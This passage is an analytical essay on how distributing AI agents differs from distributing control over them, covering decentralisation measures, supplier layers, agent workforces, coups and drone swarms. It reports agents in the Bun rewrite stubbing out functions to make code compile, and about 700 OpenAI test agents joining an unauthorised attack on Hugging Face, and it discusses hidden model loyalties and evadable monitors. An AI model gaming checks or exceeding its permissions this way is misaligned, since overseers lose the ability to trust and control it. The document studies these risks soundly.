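# Distributed AI architecture versus distributed control over AI

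## How a system is built and who directs it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Once one agent works, its operator can run more copies for little more than the price of the computing time. If ten thousand agents handle a retail chain's invoices, customer letters and stock orders, how many parties decide what they do?

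A system's architecture is how its work is divided among models, agents and machines. Control is the ability to direct the system, change it or stop it. If a retail chain uses ten thousand AI agents, its architecture is distributed, but the number of parties in control could be much smaller. There could be one if head office writes all the agents' instructions, or several hundred if each shop is a franchise with its own agents. There could also be one if every agent runs on a model that a single supplier can withdraw, though the shopkeepers would not see this.

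### Three meanings of "decentralised"

Blockchain developers, who build shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central bookkeeper, ran into this ambiguity first. Vitalik Buterin (2017), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, observed in an essay that FEE republished that two online explanations used nearly the same pair of diagrams but swapped the labels "decentralised" and "distributed". He separated three axes of decentralisation. Architectural decentralisation concerns how many physical computers make up the system and how many can fail at once without stopping it. Political decentralisation concerns how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers. Logical decentralisation concerns whether the system looks like one object or a swarm. His test for it is whether both halves would keep working if the system, including its users and providers, were cut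 in two.

A traditional corporation is centralised on all three axes. A blockchain runs on many machines and, in Buterin's view, no one is in charge of it, but it is logically centralised because it keeps a single agreed record. The closest example to a large force of agents is a content delivery network, a fleet of servers that stores copies of web pages close to their readers. It has many machines and would keep working if cut in half, but one company runs it. Buterin called many of his placements rough and debatable.

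A year later a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in such networks, published a reply, *The Four Horsemen of Centralization* (Yahya, 2018). Yahya accepted that all three things exist but argued that only the distribution of power should be called decentralisation. He pointed out that computer science already has terms for the others, such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for many machines and "unified" for a single data model. He defined a network as decentralised to the degree that control over it is spread across a large and representative base of independent human actors.

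"Independent" is the most useful word in that definition. Yahya wrote that a thousand actors don't make a network less centralised if one company or person already influences what they do. "Representative" is more doubtful. He meant that a network stays centralised while the interests of those who hold power diverge from everyone else's, but this combines two separate questions, how many controllers there are and how well they serve others.

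Architecture can still affect power under Yahya's narrower use of the word. Buterin thought that architectural centralisation often leads to political centralisation, but not always, since the people who maintain a parliament's chamber do not gain much say over its laws. Whether control of a given part of a system brings control over decisions has to be settled case by case.

### One model or many agents, one controller or many

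Crossing the two questions gives four combinations.

| | One controller | Many controllers |
|---|---|---|
| **One model** | A traveller has one assistant book a trip | Thousands of firms each run their own copy of a published model |
| **Many agents** | A company runs thousands of agents as its workforce | Rival firms send their own agents to bargain in a shared market |

Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI could threaten human survival, uses a similar grid to classify delegation. It lists the number of humans first, so "single/multi" means one human stakeholder who delegates to several AI systems. A stakeholder can be an institution if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. The "multi/single" case differs slightly from the table's top right corner, because stakeholders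 who share one running system have to agree on what it does, whereas firms with separate copies of a model can each decide what their own copy does.

Critch and Krueger did not expect powerful systems to stay in the single/single case, with one stakeholder and one system. They called this view the multiplicity thesis. They argued that outsiders will want a share in a powerful system and that its creators may disagree about how to use it. Its creators also have reason to sell copies, and rivals have reason to build their own.

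The history of computer networks points the other way. Rosenthal (2024), in *Decentralized Systems Aren't*, drew on decades of work on such networks, including one he co-founded for libraries to preserve one another's journals. About every ten minutes, Bitcoin, the first blockchain currency, rewards whichever computer wins a race to add the next block of transactions. Rosenthal calculated that with 600,000 equal machines in the race, the average one would wait some eleven years for its first reward and would be obsolete long before then. So the owners joined pools that share out small, frequent payments. At one point a single pool, GHash.io, had more than 51 per cent of the network's computing power, although the machines remained numerous and scattered. The two accounts are compatible, because the number of systems and participants can rise while fewer people make the decisions.

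*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first arise as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pool their skills. If so, the difference between distributed architecture and distributed control would matter a great deal. The paper notes that the agents may be copies of a single base model, so one would have to count the controllers rather than the agents to learn who held the capability.

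### Six places where control can sit

A layer of control is one place from which someone can direct, change or stop a system. Six of them matter for AI agents:

- **Instructions:** the goals, prompts and permissions that an agent works from.
- **Model weights:** the numbers that training has fixed in a model. Whoever holds them can retrain the model or withhold it.
- **Computing hardware:** the chips and data centres on which the model runs.
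- **Platform rules:** the terms of the service or marketplace through which an agent reaches its users and tools.
- **Ownership:** legal title to the agents or to the company behind them, and with it the right to replace whoever writes the instructions.
- **Legal jurisdiction:** the state whose courts and officials can give orders to the holders of the other layers.

A different party may control each layer of the same product. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. The customer writes the instructions, HubSpot sets the platform's rules, and the agent runs on an OpenAI model, which the customer cannot replace with another company's. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers this product among 30 widely used ones, notes that neither the platform nor the customer can fully see or control what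 the other contributes.

Nearly all of the 30 products relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies incorporated in the United States made 21 of the products, and those incorporated in China made five. A buyer comparing the 30 is therefore mostly choosing among three sources of models and two legal systems. These figures count products at the end of 2025, based on public documents and correspondence with developers, and do not measure market share.

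Buterin had described the same pattern in blockchains. In one of his scenarios, 70 per cent of Bitcoin-style "miners", the people whose machines add the blocks, work in one country, and its government seizes their equipment. In another, most of the mining hardware comes from one manufacturer, which is bribed or coerced into building in a way to shut the machines down at will. In both, thousands of separate owners would lose the use of their machines through one decision by a government or manufacturer they don't control.

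### Directing, stopping and leaving

The hardware scenario involves the power to stop an agent, either by halting it or by withholding something it needs. This is narrower than a manager's power to direct staff, which is the ability to decide what they do. For example, a utility company can cut off an office's electricity but can't decide what letters the office writes.

Critch and Krueger made a related distinction between instruction, which means telling a system what it should do, and control, which means keeping or regaining hold of a situation when instruction fails, for example by shutting the system down or dismantling it. This is narrower than the definition of control above. They conceded that unplugging a machine could be called an instruction, but said it is a special one because it overrides all the others.

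That override also gives a supplier some power to direct a customer's agents. The supplier can say what would make it switch them off, and the customer may then behave accordingly. Such threats work for demands that the supplier can state in advance and check afterwards, such as a ban on certain uses, but they are a poor way to direct day-to-day work such as invoicing. Whoever holds the model's weights is in a stronger position than the electricity company, because retraining the model changes how every agent built on it behaves, whatever the customers' instructions.

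Principals cannot always easily stop their own agents. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop in 20 of the 30 products. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop option, and on some business platforms customers could only halt every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Some controls may be undocumented, so these figures probably slightly understate how many products can be stopped.

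How much power a supplier gains from being able to stop a system depends on exit, the principal's ability to move to another supplier at a bearable cost and in useful time. Buterin described an online community that uses one central forum because it is convenient, but whose members generally understand that they will all move elsewhere if the owners abuse their position. The forum is a single point in the architecture, yet its owners have little power over the community. A business that could rebuild its agents on a rival's model within a year, but would go bankrupt after a month without them, has no effective exit.

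Nine of the 30 products, mostly ones sold to businesses, explicitly let users choose among models from different providers. This helps if one company raises its prices or has a breakdown. It helps less against a government decision, because a customer who switches from one American model to another stays in the same jurisdiction. A customer's ability to leave therefore has to be checked separately at each layer.

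### What makes a world multipolar

A world is multipolar when several actors can each pursue their own aims and refuse the others, and none can direct or stop all the rest. This definition does not depend on the number of AI systems. If two governments each held one very large model and neither could coerce the other, the world would be multipolar with only two AI systems.

People who write about the future of AI often contrast a single superintelligent system under one global authority with a varied network of AI agents, people and hybrid organisations that cooperate through shared protocols and norms. Each picture fixes both how many systems there are and how many parties are in charge. Neither clearly accounts for a varied network that belongs to one company, although the second picture's list of participants does not rule it out. A network counts as multipolar if its members can say no,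 and a description of its parts, however diverse, does not establish that they can.

### Counting the controllers

Political scientists faced a similar counting problem with parliaments, where a chamber may hold ten parties of which two matter. Their standard tool is the effective number. Write each party's share of the seats as a fraction, square the fractions, add them up and divide one by the total:

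N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

When the parties have equal shares, the result is the number of parties, so four parties with a quarter each give four. Unequal shares give a lower result. For agents, the sum of squares is the chance that two agents drawn at random, with the first put back before the second is drawn, have the same controller.

If three owners hold 600, 300 and 100 of a network's 1,000 agents, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The squares of these shares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46, so the effective number of controllers is 1/0.46, or about 2.2. If the network settles its common affairs by majority, with one vote per agent, the owner of 600 wins every time, even though the effective number of controllers is above two.

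Taagepera (2005), in *Conservation of balance in the size of parties*, illustrated the fault with two parliaments. Seat shares of 52–18–10–10–10 and 38–38–21–2–1 both yield an effective number of 3.00, but one party has a majority only in the first. Golosov (2009), in *The Effective Number of Parties*, objected more generally that the formula tends to give unrealistically high values once the largest share passes half. Taagepera proposed adding an index of balance, which runs from 0 for utter imbalance to 1 for perfect equality. The index is 0.41 for his first parliament and 0.60 for his second. For the three owners it is about 0.46, close to the typical value across the 603 elections he examined, so it does not show that one owner can outvote the others.

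The minimum controlling coalition is the smallest number of parties who together hold enough control to decide for the whole system. Srinivasan and Lee proposed a version of this measure for blockchains in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017), the fewest entities that together reach 51 per cent.

| Split of control | Sum of squares | Effective number | Minimum coalition for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
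| 600 / 300 / 100 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 400 / 350 / 250 | 0.345 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 52 / 18 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 38 / 38 / 21 / 2 / 1 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 2 |
| One party holds everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both measures need care. A majority share gives control only if some rule ties decisions to shares. If the three owners run their agents side by side, the largest has no authority over the other 400, and the owners may be independent of one another. The minimum coalition also depends on the threshold. Under a two-thirds rule, the owner of 600 needs an ally, so the minimum coalition rises to two, although that owner can still block any decision alone. Harding makes a related objection in *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, which is that a minority can do damage. In Bitcoin, miners with less than half of the computing power can undo recent payments if they are willing to bear the cost.

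Harding also complained that participants can fake most of the quantities that go into such measures. The problem is worse with agents because they are easy to copy. If someone who owns 100 of 1,000 agents starts 900 more, they then own 1,000 of 1,900, a majority. This gives them control if votes are allocated by agent, but otherwise changes only the statistic. Measuring shares of something scarce, such as money or computing power, is safer than measuring shares of agents.

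### The most concentrated layer

If the three owners all rent the same model, the effective number of owners is still 2.2, but the effective number of model suppliers is one. The effective number for the network therefore depends on which layer is measured.

Srinivasan and Lee would take the lower of the two. They listed the subsystems that a blockchain needs, found the minimum coalition for each, and used the smallest as the system's score. In 2017, it took 456 of Bitcoin's large holders to reach half of the coins in large accounts, and five miners to reach half of the mining. Most users ran the same program, so the software subsystem scored one, and so did Bitcoin as a whole. Rosenthal argued, without using numbers, that a system is only as decentralised as the least decentralised layer in its stack. His example was the internet, whose machines can exchange data directly but find one another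 through a directory of names that depends on a small set of root servers.

It is hard to decide which layers to count, and Srinivasan and Lee admitted that the choice determines the result. For example, anyone who considers a founder and spokesman essential will give Ethereum a score of one because of Buterin. Harding defended the shared software that had given Bitcoin its low score. He argued that a second program would make more work for code reviewers and raise the risk of an accidental split, while developers who saw something improper in the existing program could warn others.

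Whether users can leave helps show which layers matter. A layer limits how plural a network is only if users cannot replace whoever controls it in useful time and with bearable losses. Shared software does not count if users can refuse an update and keep running the old version, and a founder does not count if people can ignore him. A government with police at the data centre does count. This suggests the hypothesis that a network is no more plural than the most concentrated layer whose controller users cannot replace. For the three owners, the result depends on how fast they could move to another model. If switching takes an afternoon, the supplier hardly matters and the main concern is the owner of 600 agents. If it takes longer than their businesses can survive, the supplier is the sole controller of the layer that counts, however the agents are divided.

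The weak point of the hypothesis is that it treats the power to stop a system as equal to the power to direct it. Three owners who depend on one supplier may pursue different aims for years, and freely refuse one another's requests, as long as the supplier never cuts them off. A network whose members could defy their single, irreplaceable supplier and keep working would refute the hypothesis. A law that required the supplier to serve everyone might produce such a network, if the courts enforced it quickly enough.

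## One owner with thousands of agents

The clearest case of many agents under one controller is a company that runs copies of a model it developed. Anthropic trains the Claude models, writes the agents' instructions and owns the agents, so the effective number of controllers, measured by ownership, is one. In September 2026 it disclosed that about 30,000 of these agents were doing research and engineering at any one time during August on its most-used internal platform (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

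A swarm of military drones under one operator has a similar structure, although the operator doesn't own the drones and answers to a chain of command. In both cases machines do work that used to need many people, each of whom could refuse to do it.

### How one person directs many agents

The 30,000 figure counts agents running at the same time, so it does not measure how much they get done. Anthropic also estimated from internal records that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work without people in any area the company measured.

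A smaller project shows more clearly how an owner directs agents. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which catches more memory errors before a program runs. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that the translation took 11 days. He used about 50 workflows, which are loops that hand out tasks to agents. In a typical loop, one agent translated or repaired some code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. At the peak, four loops ran at once with 16 agents each.

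When something went wrong, Sumner changed the loop instead of correcting the code by hand. At one stage he wanted every part of the program to compile, meaning to translate without errors into a form a computer can run. Some agents achieved this by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, and justified the workarounds in long comments. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

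Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents were fast partly because Bun already had a test suite with around a million checks, and few jobs in a company come with anything similar. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of its Claude Fable 5 model that was not yet public. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Sumner thought that without the agents the program would realistically have stayed in Zig, so they did not replace three engineers.

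### Why such a workforce concentrates power

A company that hires a thousand people gets a thousand different consciences, most of which it can't judge well when hiring. A thousand copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy follows an instruction, the others probably will too. Likewise, if the developer has trained the model to refuse a request, the owner can't expect to find a more willing copy. An owner without the model's weights has to accept the refusal or try another supplier.

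The owner can also reach every copy directly. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagined a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do nearly anything a person can. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no time to oversee 200,000 employees, but Patel suggested that copies of an AI chief executive could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its code and conduct all its negotiations. The firm would then follow one plan much more closely than any large company can today.

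Even loyal middle managers limit the power of the person at the top. If each manager can supervise ten people, a workforce of 30,000 needs four levels of managers below that person (3,000, 300, 30 and 3). An order from the top passes through four people before it reaches a worker, and any of them may soften, delay or forget it. A coordinating program can send the same order to 30,000 agents at once, as Sumner did on a smaller scale when he changed the rule for his reviewers.

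Automation also leaves fewer employees who could refuse, leak or quit. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Bloomberg's Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure added to public anxiety about the technology. An agent has no career to give up in protest, and it can contact a journalist only if its owner's systems allow it.

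An unlawful project is less likely to be reported if fewer people know about it. Suppose a project needs 1,000 informed employees, each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, and they decide independently. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If agents do most of the work and only ten people need to know, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. The true figure for the small group is probably higher, because real employees influence one another and a manager would choose the ten for their loyalty. Anthropic has published a scenario with a similar reduction in staff. According to The Decoder, it describes companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans keep control of the direction.

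These effects can occur without full automation, but their size depends on how much is automated. Patel described his essay as loose speculation and was only 25 per cent sure that it roughly matched how such firms would work. Where people still supervise the agents closely, as at Anthropic, those people can object.

### The case for leaving decisions on the spot

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that one centre cannot direct everything well, however obedient its subordinates are, because much of the knowledge behind good decisions is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. For example, a haulier knows which lorry will come back half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which surplus stock could cover a shortage. No planner could collect all this in time to use it, so Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions.

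In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) asked what happens to this argument if AI can collect the knowledge after all. In their model, a headquarters deals with two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. All three decide how much effort to invest, and no contract can fully specify that effort. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

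The managers cannot team up without headquarters, so a manager's reward for extra effort is one third of what the effort adds when all three work together, plus one sixth of what it adds when she works only with headquarters, plus one half of what it adds when she works by herself.

Two numbers then determine who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more her effort is worth if headquarters directs both cafés together. The autonomy parameter, α, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the value of her effort she could realise without headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, λ multiplies the one-sixth term, but the one-half term disappears because she has no café of her own to fall back on. If she owns her café, she keeps the one-half term, scaled by α. Her incentive is stronger under central ownership when

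λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

If she could realise a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), central ownership is better once coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60 per cent. It can also be better at smaller gains, because headquarters invests more when it owns the cafés.

The model represents Hayek's argument by assuming that a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, which she cannot hand over. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café adds nothing, because headquarters lacks the knowledge needed to run it. The gain from coordination therefore no longer affects the comparison, while the manager still benefits from having a café to fall back on. Under this assumption, local ownership always produces more.

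Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argued that AI weakens the assumption because it can turn records, conversations and expert habits into data that a company can store and copy. In their example, Walmart analysts at headquarters can learn from detailed sales data that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, which only a local shopkeeper might once have noticed. Once headquarters can obtain such knowledge, the comparison between λ and α applies again. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's workshop slides add a limit on how many bodies of local knowledge a headquarters can process. As AI raises the limit, more of them move to the centre.

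The transfer problem hardly arises with a company's own agents. A shop manager who resigns takes much of what she has learned with her, and she can use that when she bargains for pay. An agent's working records are normally on machines the company controls, so the company can pass them to the next agent. Making sense of the records of 30,000 agents is harder for the people in charge, so Hayek's argument still partly applies there.

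In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Goldfarb replied that knowledge can also move from the centre to the edge. In a franchise, many local decisions already follow a manual, while the skill in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. A capable AI system could let a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock without the franchise. The slides partly support him. In their simpler model, with one headquarters and one entrepreneur, who should be the owner depends on whose investment adds more, even when knowledge is transferable.

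The empirical evidence does not settle the question either. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson pointed to rising concentration in retail, finance and utilities, and to more franchising. Much of the research on concentration predates AI agents, so the trend may have other causes, including older information technology. Goldfarb cited an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge, but this does not show who would own the resulting business. His argument is weakest inside a company that has replaced its local managers with agents, because no independent local person is left to receive headquarters' knowledge. It is stronger between companies, where a small firm with good agents could do without a larger partner.

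### Seizing power without followers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a similar argument about states. People who want to seize a government illegally have always needed others' help. Soldiers must take control of buildings, officials must keep ministries running, and enough workers must turn up to sustain the economy. Any of these groups can refuse, so even a dictator has to keep many people content or afraid. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a very small group could seize power without their help.

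The three authors described several ways this could happen. A head of state or general could introduce AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that ministries and armed forces later adopt. A few people could keep exclusive access to systems far better at strategy, hacking and weapons design than anything their opponents have. This last danger would be greatest if a developer automated its own research and pulled well ahead of its rivals.

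The argument assumes that AI becomes at least as good as skilled people at the jobs a seizure of power depends on, including some physical ones. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson listed perception, dexterity and rare situations among the things that AI has trouble learning. They did not rely on these limitations, since their workshop assumed transformative AI. Davidson and his co-authors, who are concerned with systems more capable than today's, do not rely on them either.

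Institutions would also have to give these systems important positions. An army that buys drones but keeps its soldiers still has people who can refuse orders. However, a coup doesn't need the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside. A leader would therefore only need to automate part of the forces and make the rest afraid to intervene.

Another assumption is that nobody else has comparable systems. Goldfarb expected AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and noted that 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. This is good evidence about publicly sold products but weaker evidence about a developer's newest systems, which its own staff can use first, as Sumner did when he rewrote Bun with an unreleased model. An exclusive lead of a few months might be enough for a coup, though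 it would matter less if the defenders' older systems could still detect the plot.

Finally, the agents have to obey their owner. Some safety researchers want AI agents to have no ambitions of their own, so that they don't try to take power. But such an agent would also be a reliable tool for anyone who configured it to help them seize power. It would not demand a share of the spoils, worry about a trial afterwards or change sides when the plot began to fail. Making AI agents unambitious could therefore make it easier for a person to seize power.

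"Perfect" is too strong for today's agents, which can follow the wording of an order and defeat its purpose, as Sumner's did when they emptied functions to make the code compile. An agent with no ambitions can also still have rules. Davidson and his co-authors proposed that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and that several parties have access to the strongest capabilities. The training constrains a general who only uses the model, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusal away without others noticing, so the audits and shared access matter more against a developer's own leaders.

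### One operator and a swarm

Among military systems, this argument applies most directly to drone swarms. Suppose one operator tells 500 drones to watch a stretch of border. Software divides the stretch among them, and when one drone fails, its neighbours spread out to cover the gap. The work is distributed and no single drone is essential, but the operator and the operator's superiors decide whether to watch that border and whether to attack someone who crosses it.

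If 500 soldiers guarded the same border, a commander who gave an unlawful order would depend on many of them to carry it out. With the swarm, the commander depends on the operator and on the technicians who charge, repair and load the drones. The operator can still refuse, but replacing one operator is much easier than replacing a battalion. An officer who wanted more checks on the swarm could require two operators to approve an attack, or place the technicians under a separate command. Either rule would restore some of the opportunities to refuse that the swarm had removed, but would slow the response.

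Hayek's problem also applies here. A soldier who sees that the people approaching are a family with a handcart can hold fire. The drones may send back the same scene, but one operator can't watch 500 video feeds. Software decides either which scenes the operator sees or how to treat the people in them, and in both cases whoever wrote and tested the software has some of the power that the soldiers used to have.

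An operator has less power to stop agents at a distance. If an enemy jams the radio link, the drones can no longer receive new orders and must follow rules set in advance. If the rule is to return home or land, the enemy can stop the whole swarm by jamming the link. If the rule is to continue the mission, the drones remain useful, but no one can recall them, even if the war has ended. A commander who chooses the second rule gives up some control while the link is down, so the swarm can at times have no operator.

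Swarms also have limits as a way to seize a country that don't apply to the general argument about AI. They can watch, threaten and destroy, but they can't run a ministry or collect taxes, and other units have their own drones and air defences. They would help a small group more in the first days of a coup than in governing afterwards.

### Owning agents without directing them

The argument that agents add to their owner's power depends on the agents doing what the owner wants. According to METR, which evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test began working together without permission in July 2026, and about 700 of them, acting outside their instructions, joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. About a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own.

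An owner cannot stop conduct it has not noticed. Measured by ownership, the effective number of controllers of a company's agents is one, even if the agents have begun to act on their own. Once they have, there may be no one who can direct them.

According to Anthropic's figures, a monitor checks every action before an agent on the platform carries it out, usually within seconds. Over August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked a little over 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A separate system examines what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases each week go to a person.

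These numbers show that Anthropic checks a great deal, but not how many harmful actions the checks missed. No one at such a company could read 100,000 records a week, so the people who write the rules for the monitors decide what the rest of the staff find out. An executive who wanted to hide something from colleagues could start by changing those rules.

The gap between owning agents and directing them may be widest at the top of a company. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone hired to act for another has aims or knowledge of their own. Patel thought a company made of copies would not have this problem among its workers, but would have a worse one between its AI chief executive and its shareholders, because the chief executive would know everything that happens in the firm and the shareholders would know as little as they do now. The shareholders could still vote to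 replace the chief executive, but they would be relying on its own reports to decide whether to do so.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied the problem to a whole economy. If between one and five companies each ran a million copies of one to three leading models, he said, roughly ten "minds" would decide almost everything. He added that nobody can yet choose the values of those minds, because researchers do not know how to give an AI system the values they intend, so he was not sure that the owners would be in charge of them. He counted a million copies as one decision-maker, as if copies always agree. The incident at OpenAI calls this into question, since 700 of the agents joined the attack and about 500 did not.

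### Power inside the organisation and outside it

Inside the organisation, power moves towards the people who can edit the agents' instructions, retrain the model and read the monitors' records. Sumner himself merged over a million lines of new code into Bun. He had read a lot of the code and checked how the reviewing agents worked, but no engineer could have read every line in the time. His employer could have required a second person's approval, as any company can. A company with many employees has some of these checks even if its leaders don't want them, but a company of agents has only the checks that its leaders or the law put in place.

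Outsiders can replace part of what the employees provided. Ghaffary reported that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own staff. The evaluators could notice and report abuse if their contracts allow it. Access alone would not let them stop an agent, so the company would still have the power to direct its agents and most of the power to stop them.

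| | A company's agent workforce | A drone swarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can direct it** | Whoever can change the instructions or retrain the model | The operator, under orders |
| **Who can stop it** | The company, and any outside supplier or government that controls something it needs | The chain of command while the link holds, and an enemy who can jam it or shoot it down |
| **Who can leave** | Employees, customers and shareholders | The operator and technicians, as far as military law allows |

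The agents don't appear in the last row because they cannot take their work elsewhere. An employee can resign and use what she knows at a rival, which gives even junior staff a little influence over their employer.

Outside the organisation, the effect depends on how strong the organisation is relative to others. If ten equal companies each take on 30,000 agents, the effective number of companies stays at ten. If one of them uses its agents so well that it grows to half the market, and the other nine split the rest equally, the sum of squared shares rises from 0.1 to about 0.28 and the effective number falls to 3.6. The market could then contain far more agents but fewer companies able to resist the largest one.

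Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predicted that firms would grow larger, industries would become more concentrated, and economic power would bring political power. In their slides, they mention lobbying, influence over the media and weaker trade unions. Unions lose influence because a strike hurts only an employer that needs the strikers, and a company that can replace them with agents within a week has little reason to negotiate.

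Patel also expected firms to grow but did not think one would inevitably take over the whole economy. He drew on the essayist Gwern Branwen's argument that a company needs profit and loss as an outside test of its internal plans. A firm that grew too large could become less exposed to that test and make expensive mistakes without knowing it. This limit acts slowly, so a company with large reserves could do its rivals and employees a lot of harm before losses forced it to change. A government could act sooner if it could still enforce its decisions against the company.

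## Cloud hosts and model suppliers that can cut off their customers

Most companies that use agents rent the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the servers from a cloud host, which sells computing and storage in its data centres. The companies write their agents' instructions, but both suppliers handle every request the agents make, and either can stop the agents.

### One request from an agent

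Suppose a restaurant supply wholesaler uses an agent to answer complaints, and a restaurant writes that twelve plates arrived broken. The agent is a program on a rented server that consults a model for each decision. It sends the model supplier a request containing the wholesaler's instructions, the email and the order record, along with a key, a secret code that identifies the wholesaler's account. If the model replies that the agent should look up the refund limit, the agent does so, adds the limit to the earlier material and sends everything back for the next decision. One complaint can take a dozen requests, so if the supplier stopped answering halfway through, a refund could be left promised but unpaid.

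If the wholesaler had bought a ready-made tool, the requests would also pass through the company that makes it.

| | Can see | Can refuse | Can slow | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool maker** | The request and the records the tool uses | A user's account | Use above a set limit | The instructions it adds and the models it offers |
| **Model supplier** | The full text of each request | An account, a type of request or access to new models | The number of requests per minute | How the model behaves |
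| **Cloud host** | Bills, storage volumes and traffic, and often the content if the customer has not encrypted it | Single services or the whole account | The amount of computing available | Prices, terms and the services on offer |

The model supplier has to process the request in readable form, so its systems handle the complaint, the order and the wholesaler's instructions. The contract determines how long the supplier may keep them and who may look at them. The host needs to know how much storage the wholesaler uses but not what the data contains, and contracts usually restrict its access to that data.

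Model suppliers often rent their machines too. Reflection, a start-up that develops open-source models, agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, $150 million a month through 2029 for chips in one of its data centres. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. From then on, Reflection can count on only about 90 days of access to the chips, and it depends on a company that sells competing models.

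A failure at one supplier also affects the companies that depend on it. Cursor, an editor whose AI agents write and change code, had problems for six and a half hours on 5 August 2026 because of a fault with Anthropic's models. The status log in Pingoru's *Investigating service degradation* (2026) lists the incident as minor, but includes Cursor's cloud agents among the affected parts. If Anthropic had deliberately refused to supply its models, it would have affected the same users.

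### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported claims that the Israeli army was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. The company began a review and on 25 September announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for one unit. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, identified it as Israel's elite intelligence Unit 8200 and commented that private companies as well as governments can now use "kill switches" against state surveillance.

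The review showed how little a host can learn if it respects its customers' privacy. Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had not opened the customer's content and had relied on its own records, such as financial statements and internal messages. These showed that the Israeli defence ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had the power to cut off the unit, but it needed journalists' reporting to learn of a reason to do so. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from seeing.

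By then the unit had apparently moved its data. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* cites sources who said the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes and left the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud, and neither the army nor Amazon commented. Moving the whole archive in a week would have required a steady flow of more than 100 gigabits a second, which few businesses could arrange.

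The effect on the unit's work is unclear. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted a spokesperson as saying that Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services to one unit and that most of the company's contract with the Israeli military remained intact.

Microsoft could refuse to store the calls the unit recorded, but it did not decide whose calls were recorded, and the surveillance could continue if Amazon accepted the archive. The refusal would have had more effect if the other large hosts had also refused. Microsoft was also under pressure from its employees and investors when it refused, and a host that had replaced most of its staff with agents would face less of this pressure.

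### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor offers its users models from several developers. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

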